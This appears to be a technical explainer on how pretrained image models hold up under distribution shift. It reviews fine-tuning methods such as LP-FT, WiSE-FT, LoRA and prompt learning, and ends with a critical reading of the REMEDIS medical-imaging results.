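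Jeon and colleagues also found that adding a debiasing method to a pretrained network does not always help. Three methods designed to counter spurious correlations, all built on ResNet-18, averaged 64.7% when trained from scratch, slightly above the plain network. With pretraining they averaged 77.8%, 3.7 points below the plain pretrained network. These averages include shifts that the methods were not designed for. The methods also had to find the bias without help, whereas Deep Feature Reweighting uses a balanced set of examples.

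The pattern also appears in tabular data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested how models pretrained to make predictions from tables perform under socioeconomic, label and geographic shifts. Models pretrained on real tables tended to score higher on the shifted data, but their drop from familiar to shifted data was no smaller.

### Deciding what counts as in-support

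To use the rule, a developer has to know whether new inputs "could reasonably" have come from the training source, and no measurement settles this. *Control+Shift* (2024) points out that any finite dataset covers only part of what its source could produce, and that test examples need not fall in the same part. Checking whether inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data would not help either. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that in high dimensions most test points lie outside it, so no weighted average of training points reproduces them. By that test, a new photo from the same camera on the same day would usually count as out-of-support.

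The boundary can also depend on a single example. If every cat in the training set is indoors and every dog outdoors, a cat on a lawn is a new combination, and the shift is out-of-support. Adding one outdoor cat arguably makes it in-support. The logistic-regression theorem shows why the case of a perfect correlation is different. Let a classifier use shape and background, which always have the same value in training. The training data then fix only the sum of the two weights, and the starting point fixes the difference between them. A pretrained start of (2, 0), with all its weight on shape, ends at (c + 1, c − 1) for some c that depends on the data. For a cat-like shape (+1) on a dog-like background (−1), the score is

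(c + 1) − (c − 1) = 2,

so the classifier follows the shape whatever c is. A start of (0, 0) gives a score of zero and no basis for a decision. Once some training photos break the pattern, the data fix both weights and the starting point no longer matters.

Pretraining could help most against a spurious correlation that has no exceptions in the training data, provided that it has already taught the model to prefer the right feature. ImageNet pretraining evidently did not do this on the version of Waterbirds without mismatched birds, where worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%. A developer can check whether errors cluster in groups that are rare in training or in inputs unlike those seen in training. If they cluster in rare groups, collecting a few balanced examples is likely to help more than switching to a larger pretrained model.

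## Adapting a pretrained model with few labels

A few well-chosen labels can be enough to adapt a good pretrained model, as the 64-photo experiment with CLIP showed. But training on labels can also reduce the robustness that made the pretrained model worth using. Radford and colleagues saw a small loss of robustness when they trained a linear head on CLIP's features, and the loss is larger when training changes the whole network. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compares these two methods for adapting a large CLIP model to ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column averages ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

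| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Linear head trained on ImageNet | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning on ImageNet | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-A, from 77.7% zero-shot to 65.4% after full fine-tuning. On ImageNet-V2, which resembles ImageNet most closely, it rose from 70.5% to 76.8%.

Ordinary validation data do not reveal how much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with two learning rates, one ten times the other, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. A developer who picks settings by ID accuracy could easily choose the less robust model. Pretraining on more data does not prevent this loss either. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024)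 reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, a CLIP model pretrained on 2 billion images had an average OOD accuracy 2.9 points lower than one pretrained on 400 million.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced much of the problem to the head. A new head usually starts with random weights, so its first predictions are wrong. Full fine-tuning updates the head and the backbone together, so the backbone changes partly to make up for the bad head. It changes only in response to the kinds of input in the training data.

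A model with two inputs and one feature shows the effect. The correct answer is 0.8·x₁ + 0.8·x₂. The backbone computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 0.6, so a head of v = 4/3 gives the correct answer for every input. In the labelled data x₂ is always 0, just as eyeshine was absent from the daytime photos in the earlier example. The table compares training the head alone with fine-tuning the whole model from v = 0.

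| | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights (b₁, b₂) after training | (0.6, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.6) |
| Head v after training | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Answer for the familiar input (1, 0); correct is 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answer for the new input (0, 1); correct is 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Each small training step changes v in proportion to b₁ and b₁ in proportion to v, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −0.36. The only positive weights that satisfy this and fit the training data (v·b₁ = 0.8) are the fine-tuned values, v = 0.8 and b₁ = 1. The weight b₂ never changes because its input is 0, which makes its gradient zero.

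In the theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, training also leaves the weights for missing directions unchanged, so a single-layer classifier keeps what it learned about them in pretraining. The two-layer model keeps its pretrained b₂ too, but training has fitted the head that multiplies b₂ to the altered b₁.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks with many inputs and k features, trained on data that leave some directions out. At every moment of fine-tuning,

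√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/|w|) / (1 + |w|)² − ε ].

Here w is the correct weight vector, φ measures how far the starting head is from the correct one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. θ is the largest angle between those features and the directions missing from the training data, and σ is the smallest average squared size of the shifted inputs along any direction. The bound is positive when the features are good and the starting head is poor, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the error. When the features are bad, the bracket is negative and the bound is uninformative.

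The formula also suggests that making φ small before the backbone starts to change would help. Kumar and colleagues do this with linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains a linear probe and uses its head as the starting point for training the whole network. In the two-input example, the head starts at 4/3 and already gets every training answer right, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features. For imperfect ones, the researchers proved that full fine-tuning fits in-distribution data better than a linear probe does, but not that LP-FT keeps the OOD error low.

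They tested the three methods on six training datasets and ten shifted test sets. The shifted sets included variants of ImageNet, satellite images from new regions, and photos, paintings and clip art for models trained on sketches. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

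The linear probe was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, with the largest gap, 79.7% to 55.5%, after training on sketches. The two exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and a reproduction of CIFAR-10's test set, where the new images closely resemble the old ones. This fits the theory, which requires test inputs in directions that the training data lack. When the researchers used the OOD test data to decide when to stop full fine-tuning, its average accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below the probe's.

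During training on a dataset of animal photos, full fine-tuning moved in-distribution (ID) features by an average of 0.0188 and out-of-distribution (OOD) features by 0.0167. The difference was small, though in the predicted direction. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) moved both by about 0.001. These results support LP-FT as a remedy more strongly than they support the exact mechanism.

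The smallest of these training sets had about 20,000 images, so the results do not directly show what happens with few labels. Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can outperform a linear probe on shifted data when the pretrained features are of lower quality.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues kept ordinary fine-tuning and repaired the model afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

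θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

With α = 0.5, the large CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, better than either of the original models on both measures. The average is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running CLIP.

If fine-tuning has changed only the head, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a dog a score of 6 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf", while the fine-tuned model gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the averaged model correctly picks "dog", because the zero-shot model had the larger gap between its scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model generally had larger gaps between its top two scores on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model had larger gaps on ImageNet.

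Averaging every layer is harder to explain, because a deep network is not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives a model no better than chance. Here θ₁ started from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Why this happens is still an open problem.

Averaging also helped on the WILDS datasets, even though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% there. Compared with the fine-tuned model, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 raised the score on shifted data by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, and lowered in-distribution performance by at most 0.3. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a smaller CLIP model. On iWildCam's new cameras, fine-tuning scored 35.6 in macro F1, while WiSE-FT scored 30.8 with α = 0.5 and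 33.1 with the best α, 0.8. The fine-tuning score comes from another research group's runs, so the comparison is rough. But the smaller zero-shot model scores only 11.0 on this task, so giving it half the weight could plausibly do harm.

Model soups average several copies fine-tuned with different settings, so training them takes more resources. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) put the memory needed to train five copies in parallel at 16 GB, compared with 3.2 GB for one.

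These methods don't protect against adversarial attacks. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compared fine-tuning methods under both natural distribution shifts and adversarial attacks. In its results, WiSE-FT averaged 66.6% across ImageNet's natural shifts, up from 62.6% for zero-shot CLIP, but scored 0% under attack. An adversarially trained version of CLIP resisted 31.2% of attacks on ImageNet photos but scored only 8.5% on unattacked ImageNet-A images, where zero-shot CLIP scores 50.1%.

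Weight averaging is also used outside image models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to language models trained to solve math problems, to combine the varied answers from early in training with the accuracy reached later.

### A benchmark with fewer labels

Singh and colleagues tested whether these methods still work when labels are scarce. They took three labelled subsets from each of three datasets:

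| Dataset | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5,000 | about 13,000 |
| iWildCam | 1,370 | 12,973 | 25,931 |
| Camelyon17 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

In their first comparison, they trained only a classifier on each frozen backbone and averaged the results over the three subset sizes. All the networks share the same ViT-B architecture. MSN is a self-supervised method that trains a network to assign a partly hidden copy of an image to the same cluster as a complete copy. Scores are accuracies in per cent, averaged over categories for iWildCam and Camelyon17. The ImageNet OOD column averages the five shifted sets that Wortsman and colleagues used.

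| Model | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 | 57.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, new classifier | 50.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| Labels (ImageNet-21k) | – | – | 16.8 | 16.9 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| Labels (ImageNet) | – | – | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| MSN (ImageNet, no labels) | 61.4 | 22.8 | 24.8 | 19.7 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
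| DINO (ImageNet, no labels) | 56.7 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |

On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP was more accurate than CLIP with a classifier trained on subsets of a few thousand labels, both on ordinary photos and on shifted images, where it led by 30 points. CLIP's text encoder already provides a classifier that works for everyday objects, and training a new one on a handful of photos per category replaces it with a worse one.

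CLIP's text-based head performs poorly where captions are of little help. On Camelyon17, zero-shot CLIP was close to chance (50%), and every model with a trained classifier beat it by at least 25 points on images from the new hospital. It was also the weakest model on iWildCam, though the gap was much smaller on images from the new cameras. Even with a trained classifier, CLIP did no better than DINO, although CLIP was pretrained on 400 million images and DINO only on ImageNet.

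The last three rows of the table compare pretraining with and without labels on the same ImageNet images. On shifted data, DINO led the supervised network by 1.3 points on iWildCam and 1.1 on Camelyon17. MSN led by 1.1 points on iWildCam but trailed by 4.4 on Camelyon17. Singh and colleagues repeated their runs only twice, and even their best-performing methods varied by up to 2 points, so a lead of one point means little. DINO's advantage was larger on familiar data, at 5.1 points on iWildCam and 3.6 on Camelyon17, which suggests it learned the task better without being any more resistant to the shift. No network size was consistently best. A smaller DINO network beat the ViT-B on Camelyon17's new hospital, while a smaller MSN network did worse than its ViT-B.

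In a second comparison, the researchers applied LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups. They counted a method as improving robustness only if both its effective and relative robustness were positive. They measured relative robustness against an MSN network without any of these methods. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for CLIP when all the training labels were available.

| Method, applied to CLIP | iWildCam, effective | iWildCam, relative | Camelyon17, relative |
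|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 8.5 | −23.2 | −28.5 |
| LP-FT | −3.6 | −6.1 | 11.3 |
| Model soup | 3.2 | −4.8 | 9.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 4.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |

On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP lies 8.5 points above the line and is still 23 points less accurate than the reference model.

The table leaves out effective robustness on Camelyon17 because the line explains only half of the variation between models there (R² = 0.50, compared with 0.96 on iWildCam and 0.94 on ImageNet).

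The methods were less dependable with few labels. On Camelyon17, LP-FT with CLIP raised OOD accuracy over the reference when all labels were available but not with 15,000 images, and model soups with CLIP failed with both 3,000 and 15,000 images. WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that improved robustness at every label count on both iWildCam and Camelyon17.

On Camelyon17, however, that success does not come from averaging, because the result is for α = 1, which gives the zero-shot weights no influence and leaves ordinary fine-tuned CLIP. Singh and colleagues report in their appendix that they started this model from CLIP's text-based head, while LP-FT starts from a head trained on the labels. That seems to be the main difference between the two, but it would be odd for a text-based head that performs at chance to produce better results. Training settings could also account for differences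 of this size. For models such as MSN, which have no text encoder, the researchers averaged the linear-probed network with its LP-FT version, and this did not help consistently.

### Ten labelled examples per class from the new setting

Singh and colleagues took all their labels from the familiar source. A developer can sometimes label a few examples in the new setting instead. Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) tested this with radar in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*. Moving limbs change the frequency of reflected radar waves, and plotting those frequencies over time gives an image that a network can classify as walking, sitting down or falling. Such systems could detect falls at home without a camera.

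The procedure had three steps:

1. Adapt a pretrained image network on all the labelled recordings from one setting.
2. Freeze the network.
3. Train a linear head on ten labelled recordings per activity from the new setting, and test it on other people there.

Only the last step therefore uses few labels. The first dataset has 2,081 recordings and the second has 17,716. The researchers tested shifts from younger to older people, from movement towards or away from the radar to sideways movement, and from one dataset to the other. The last shift changes the radar, the rooms and the participants at once.

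Besides freezing the network or fine-tuning all of it, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to change a large network by training few numbers. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + s · B · A.

LoRA adds a trained update, s·B·A, to a layer's pretrained weights W₀, where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scale. For a layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs, W₀ has 147,456 weights. With a width of 8, A and B have 6,144 between them, about 4% as many. The update can change the layer in only eight independent directions, so most of what the layer learned in pretraining stays unchanged. PiSSA, a variant, initializes A and B from the eight strongest directions of W₀.

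The table gives accuracy in per cent for small ViT networks with about 22 million weights. The supervised one learned from ImageNet labels.

| Backbone | Adaptation in the first setting | Older people | Sideways movement | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | none | 66.3 | 29.3 | 55.3 |
| DINOv3 | none | 64.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| Supervised | LoRA | 77.2 | 75.8 | 57.3 |
| DINOv3 | LoRA | – | 80.5 | 65.5 |
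| DINOv3 | PiSSA | 77.5 | 83.6 | 66.9 |
| DINOv3 | all weights | 82.1 | 81.4 | 30.9 |

Full fine-tuning worked best on the mildest shift but very badly on the largest, a new dataset, where it cut DINOv3's accuracy from 63.9% to 30.9%. The head had trained on examples from that dataset, so fine-tuning must have removed or hidden useful information in the features. Freezing the network had the opposite weakness and did badly on sideways movement. Only the methods that changed few weights avoided very low accuracy on all three shifts.

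Replacing the supervised backbone with DINOv3 added 8.2 points with LoRA and 8.8 with PiSSA on the new dataset, an average of 8.5. The average gain on sideways movement was 3.5 points. These gains are evidence that DINOv3 is a better starting point for radar plots, but they do not isolate the effect of training without labels, because DINOv3 also learned from far more images than the supervised network.

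The ten labels per class were essential on the harder shifts. When the researchers reused the head from the first setting without retraining it, accuracy on sideways movement was at most 47.2%, and no method on the new dataset beat the 29.4% achieved by always predicting the most common activity.

Other recent results also show that full fine-tuning is risky when labels are scarce. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained networks to find manipulated regions in photographs. LoRA beat full fine-tuning for every size of DINOv3, lost less accuracy when the test images had been processed further, and still worked with a small training set on which full fine-tuning collapsed.

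A pretrained backbone's advantage over training from scratch can shrink or disappear when labels are very scarce. *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) compared DINOv3 with networks trained from scratch on images of borehole walls, using 80 labelled images or fewer. In finding natural fractures, DINOv3 scored 47.5 with five labelled images, while no network trained from scratch on all 80 scored above 33.1. In two other tasks, its lead shrank or disappeared at the smallest label counts. For cracks caused by drilling, it led only with 20 or more images. A network may need a minimum number of examples before it can use its pretrained features on images this unlike photographs.

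### Limiting how much fine-tuning changes

LoRA is one of many methods that restrict fine-tuning. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared several on the same CLIP model and added their own, GMixout. It trains a random tenth of the weights at a time and holds the rest at a running average of the model's recent values. After many steps, it updates the average and draws a new tenth. The averaging makes the final network resemble a model soup but requires only one training run.

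The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for iWildCam, where it gives macro F1 on new cameras. The ImageNet shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. For DomainNet, the researchers trained on one style of image, such as sketches, and tested on the others.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | DomainNet, new styles | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 | 12.7 |
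| Linear probe | 77.0 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 36.4 |
| LP-FT | – | – | 60.0 | 31.8 |
| Model soup | 84.4 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 37.6 |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 35.9 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 38.4 |

How much to restrict fine-tuning depends on how close the task is to the pretraining data. DomainNet contains drawings and photos of everyday things, which CLIP already recognizes, and most kinds of training lowered its score there below zero-shot. Night-time wildlife photos from a fixed camera are much less like web images, and on iWildCam full fine-tuning tripled the zero-shot score. The linear probe, which cannot change the features, reached only 24.7. GMixout scored highest in every distribution-shift column of the table, but it beat the next-best method by less than a point on ImageNet's shifts and on iWildCam.

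Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets where it was tested, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found. One likely reason is that CLIP's text encoder can supply a good classification head from the start, which removes the problem LP-FT was designed to solve. GMixout kept a good balance between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy when ImageNet was reduced to anywhere from 25 to 200 images per category.

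Morelli and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changes CLIP's features using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange a set of images in the same way. Their method, SAE-FT, splits CLIP's features into thousands of recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". During fine-tuning, it penalises concepts that appear in an image's features but were absent from CLIP's original features for that image. A simpler method, L2, adds a penalty of λ·|r − r₀|², where r₀ is CLIP's original feature vector for an image and r is the current one.

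| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | Similarity to CLIP's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 0.40 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 0.83 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 1.00 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 0.99 |

These results support the idea that fine-tuning reduces robustness by distorting features. Every method that kept the features close to CLIP's gained about 5 points on the shifted sets without losing accuracy on ImageNet. The newer methods have added little. The best method in 2026 beat WiSE-FT, which dates from 2021, by 0.2 points on the shifted sets and 1.2 on ImageNet. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the main benefit of SAE-FT over the plain penalty is that it makes the changes easier to inspect.

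Staying close to the original features is less useful when they suit the task poorly. On iWildCam's new cameras, the L2 penalty scored 34.7 and full fine-tuning 35.6. SAE-FT, which lets the model reweight its existing concepts, reached 38.1, though its results varied by 1.6 between runs. Further training without labels can also improve such features. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) raised SigLIP 2's score on new cameras from 11.3 to 16.9 with more self-supervised training, and to 21.4 by also using metadata.

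Two other papers show that updating far fewer parameters can be enough. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) trained 20.5 million parameters instead of more than 80 million and reports its largest gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) updated a single layer of CLIP and did about as well on ImageNet and its shifts as full fine-tuning, LP-FT and WiSE-FT. It also found that several leading robust fine-tuning methods got worse on both ID and OOD data when trained longer, so part of their robustness may come from stopping early.

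Probing a frozen network also requires choosing which layer's features to use. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained linear heads on every layer of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The last layers worked well on data close to the pretraining images, but middle layers became more useful as the distribution shift grew, for example on images with heavy speckle noise.

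### Learning the prompt, or using no labels

With CLIP, it is also possible to train the text that describes each category. CoOp replaces the words around the category name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors that it learns from labelled images. CoCoOp also adjusts these vectors to each image. Both methods keep CLIP's networks frozen. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) lists results for both methods with CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same four ImageNet shifts.

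| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| CoOp | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| CoCoOp | 71.0 | 59.9 |

Both prompt methods improve on zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and on the shifted data, whereas the new classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on few labels did worse than zero-shot on both. The prompt methods start from a head that already works, but they gain less on shifted data than on ImageNet. Given its gain on ImageNet, CoOp would have reached about 62.6% on the shifts if it had followed a logit line with a slope of 1. That is 3 points more than it achieved, so it probably lost some of CLIP's effective robustness.

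The choice among such methods seems to matter little. *Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) trained six of them on 16 images per ImageNet category. Their accuracy was 63.0–66.4% on ImageNet, 54.7–57.8% on ImageNet-V2 and 33.0–36.5% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Adjusting CLIP to the unlabeled test images can do better on the shifted sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 such methods. The best, TPS, slightly adjusts the text vector of each category for every test image. It makes many altered copies of the image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and changes the vectors so that CLIP's predictions for them become more certain. TPS scored 63.0% on the four ImageNet shifts and 70.3% on ImageNet.

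Most of the gain came from the altered copies rather than the adjustment. A method that takes a vote over the confident predictions on those copies, with no training, scored 60.9%. TPT, an older method that adjusts the prompt, gained only about 4 points of accuracy from running 20 adjustment steps instead of one, but the 20 steps took 15 times as long.

Zero-shot CLIP, however, scored 25.5% on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C, and TPS scored only 27.4%. The best method on these corruptions, BATCLIP, reached 30.9% but gained almost nothing on the natural shifts. Two other methods scored below 5% on corrupted images. Huang and colleagues concluded that no approach is best for every kind of shift, so a developer without labelled examples from the new setting has no safe way to choose among them.

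## Medical imaging: the REMEDIS experiments

The experiments on REMEDIS, a training recipe from Google, are the most extensive test of whether self-supervised pretraining can both reduce the need for expert labels and help a model cope with a new hospital. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to six diagnostic tasks, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in 2023.

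### Three stages of training

1. The network learns to label the pictures in JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million everyday images.
2. The network continues with SimCLR, the contrastive method, on unlabelled medical images of the kind it will have to read, such as chest X-rays.
3. The whole network trains on labelled medical images for the diagnostic task.

The second stage used the usual random crops, colour changes and blurring, plus rotation. For X-rays and mammograms the researchers also evened out the contrast, and for mammograms they added slight stretching, since breast tissue deforms during a scan. The same learning rate and temperature worked well on every task, which supports their claim that the recipe needs little customisation. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on 200,000 images took about a day on 64 cores of Google's AI chips, and pretraining on the largest collections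 took up to a week on 256 cores.

Azizi and colleagues compared REMEDIS with two supervised baselines that skip its second stage. The JFT baseline starts from the same JFT-300M network as REMEDIS, and the ImageNet baseline starts from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, which is the usual practice in medical imaging. Both received as much tuning as REMEDIS.

### Six tasks and their shifts

The tasks cover five kinds of image: skin photos, retinal photos, chest X-rays, tissue slides and mammograms.

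| Task | Unlabelled images | Original site, labelled training set | New site | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 207,000 | US telemedicine service, 15,340 cases | Skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand | cameras, patients, many more cancers |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 2.3 million | Thailand, 3,874 images | Australia | cameras, patients, rate of disease |
| Chest X-ray findings | 216,000 studies | Stanford, 201,055 images | National Institutes of Health, Maryland | patients, software and terminology |
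| Cancer in lymph nodes | 50 million patches | Breast cancer, 216 cases | Colorectal cancer, Graz in Austria | scanner, type of cancer |
| Colorectal cancer survival | the same 50 million | Graz, 1984–2007, 2,236 cases | Graz, 2008–2013 | scanner, clinical practice |
| Mammography | 77,000 cases | UK, 26,739 cases | Chicago | scanner, patients |

Macular oedema is a swelling at the centre of the retina. The model must predict from an ordinary photo whether a three-dimensional scan would show a thickened retina. The survival task is to predict whether a patient will die of the cancer within five years, and the mammography task is to predict whether a biopsy will confirm cancer within 39 months.

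The unlabelled images came from the original site or from other collections, not from the new site. For mammography, the paper also lists an unlabelled set from the Chicago hospital, but describes the pretraining set as British and Indian images. This setting is harder than the Camelyon17 experiments with SwAV, which pretrained the network on unlabelled slides from the same hospital it was tested on.

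Azizi and colleagues tested each model on held-out images from the original site (ID), on images from a new site without any new labels (OOD), and on the new site after further fine-tuning with 10%, 20%, 50% or all of that site's labelled training images. Their goal, which they call "data-efficient generalisation", is a model that scores higher at a new site without new labels and needs fewer labels there to reach a given standard, with no loss of performance at the original site.

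### Results at the original site

The skin task uses top-3 accuracy, the share of cases where the right condition is among the model's three best guesses. The other tasks use AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | ImageNet baseline | JFT baseline | REMEDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
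| Skin | 0.900 (0.897–0.903) | 0.923 (0.922–0.925) | 0.926 (0.925–0.928) |
| Macular oedema | 0.887 (0.886–0.887) | 0.891 (0.889–0.892) | 0.902 (0.900–0.902) |
| Chest X-ray | 0.818 (0.818–0.819) | 0.816 (0.815–0.816) | 0.833 (0.832–0.833) |
| Lymph nodes | 0.856 (0.851–0.864) | 0.916 (0.916–0.917) | 0.954 (0.950–0.960) |
| Survival | 0.714 (0.712–0.715) | 0.699 (0.698–0.699) | 0.748 (0.747–0.748) |
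| Mammography | 0.852 (0.848–0.856) | 0.869 (0.866–0.872) | 0.870 (0.868–0.872) |

REMEDIS beat the JFT baseline significantly on every task except mammography. The gains were large on the two pathology tasks and small elsewhere. The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of up to 11.5% over a "strong supervised baseline". It comes from the lymph node task and compares REMEDIS (0.954) with the weaker ImageNet baseline (0.856). Against the JFT baseline, the largest relative gain is 7%, on the survival task.

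The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty because they come from repeating the training up to ten times, which captures random variation in training but not in the choice of test patients. The survival test at the new site has only 168 patients. By the standard formula, an AUC of about 0.71 on so few patients has a standard error of at least 0.04, which is close to the gain from REMEDIS there. Testing both models on the same patients cancels only part of this uncertainty.

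### Results at the new site without new labels

REMEDIS also scored higher than both baselines at every new site. The last column of this table is a rough check for effective robustness. It gives the score REMEDIS would have at each new site if its lead over the JFT baseline were the same, on the logit scale, as at the original site.

| Task | JFT baseline | REMEDIS | Expected from ID gain |
|---|---|---|---|
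| Skin | 0.755 (0.750–0.760) | 0.763 (0.760–0.769) | 0.763 |
| Macular oedema | 0.718 (0.715–0.720) | 0.731 (0.727–0.736) | 0.741 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.785 (0.781–0.788) | 0.798 (0.796–0.800) | 0.804 |
| Lymph nodes | 0.791 (0.790–0.792) | 0.876 (0.876–0.876) | 0.878 |
| Survival | 0.664 (0.661–0.667) | 0.712 (0.710–0.714) | 0.716 |
| Mammography | 0.711 (0.709–0.715) | 0.725 (0.724–0.726) | 0.713 |

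REMEDIS did better than expected only in mammography, by 0.012. By this measure, it has positive relative robustness on all six tasks but little effective robustness. Its models are better at the diagnostic task, and they keep most of that improvement at another site.

This conclusion depends on the slope of the line, which Azizi and colleagues did not estimate. Researchers have also mostly checked such lines for accuracy, not AUC. On lymph nodes, the two supervised baselines suggest a much flatter line, with a slope of about 0.3, which would put REMEDIS about 0.05 above the line's prediction. Two models are too few to estimate the line reliably, so it is unclear whether the lymph node result includes some extra robustness.

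### How many new labels REMEDIS saves

To measure the saving in labels, the researchers looked for the smallest share f of the new site's labelled images at which

score of REMEDIS with share f ≥ score of the supervised baseline with all of them.

They give the range of f as 1% to 33% in the abstract and 6% to 33% later in the paper. REMEDIS needed 6% to 33% of the labels to match the JFT baseline and 1% to 31% to match the ImageNet baseline, so the abstract combines the lowest ImageNet figure with the highest JFT figure. The abstract of the journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023), keeps the wider range. In *Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision*, a post on Google's research blog, Azizi and Culp (2023) describe it as a 3- to 100-fold reduction in labels and in one place attribute this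 to the JFT comparison, where the reduction is about 3- to 17-fold.

| Task | JFT baseline, all new labels | REMEDIS, all new labels | Share REMEDIS needed to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.844 (0.842–0.845) | 0.864 (0.863–0.866) | 33% |
| Macular oedema | 0.755 (0.750–0.761) | 0.816 (0.811–0.821) | 7% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.825 (0.824–0.826) | 0.835 (0.834–0.836) | 17% |
| Lymph nodes | 0.905 (0.897–0.911) | 0.958 (0.956–0.960) | 6% |
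| Survival | 0.760 (0.757–0.763) | 0.798 (0.792–0.804) | 14% |
| Mammography | 0.734 (0.732–0.736) | 0.750 (0.749–0.751) | 9% |

Without new labels, REMEDIS scored 0.798 on chest X-rays and 0.725 on mammography, below the fully retrained baseline's 0.825 and 0.734. These results contradict one passage in the paper, which says that REMEDIS needed no new labels for either task.

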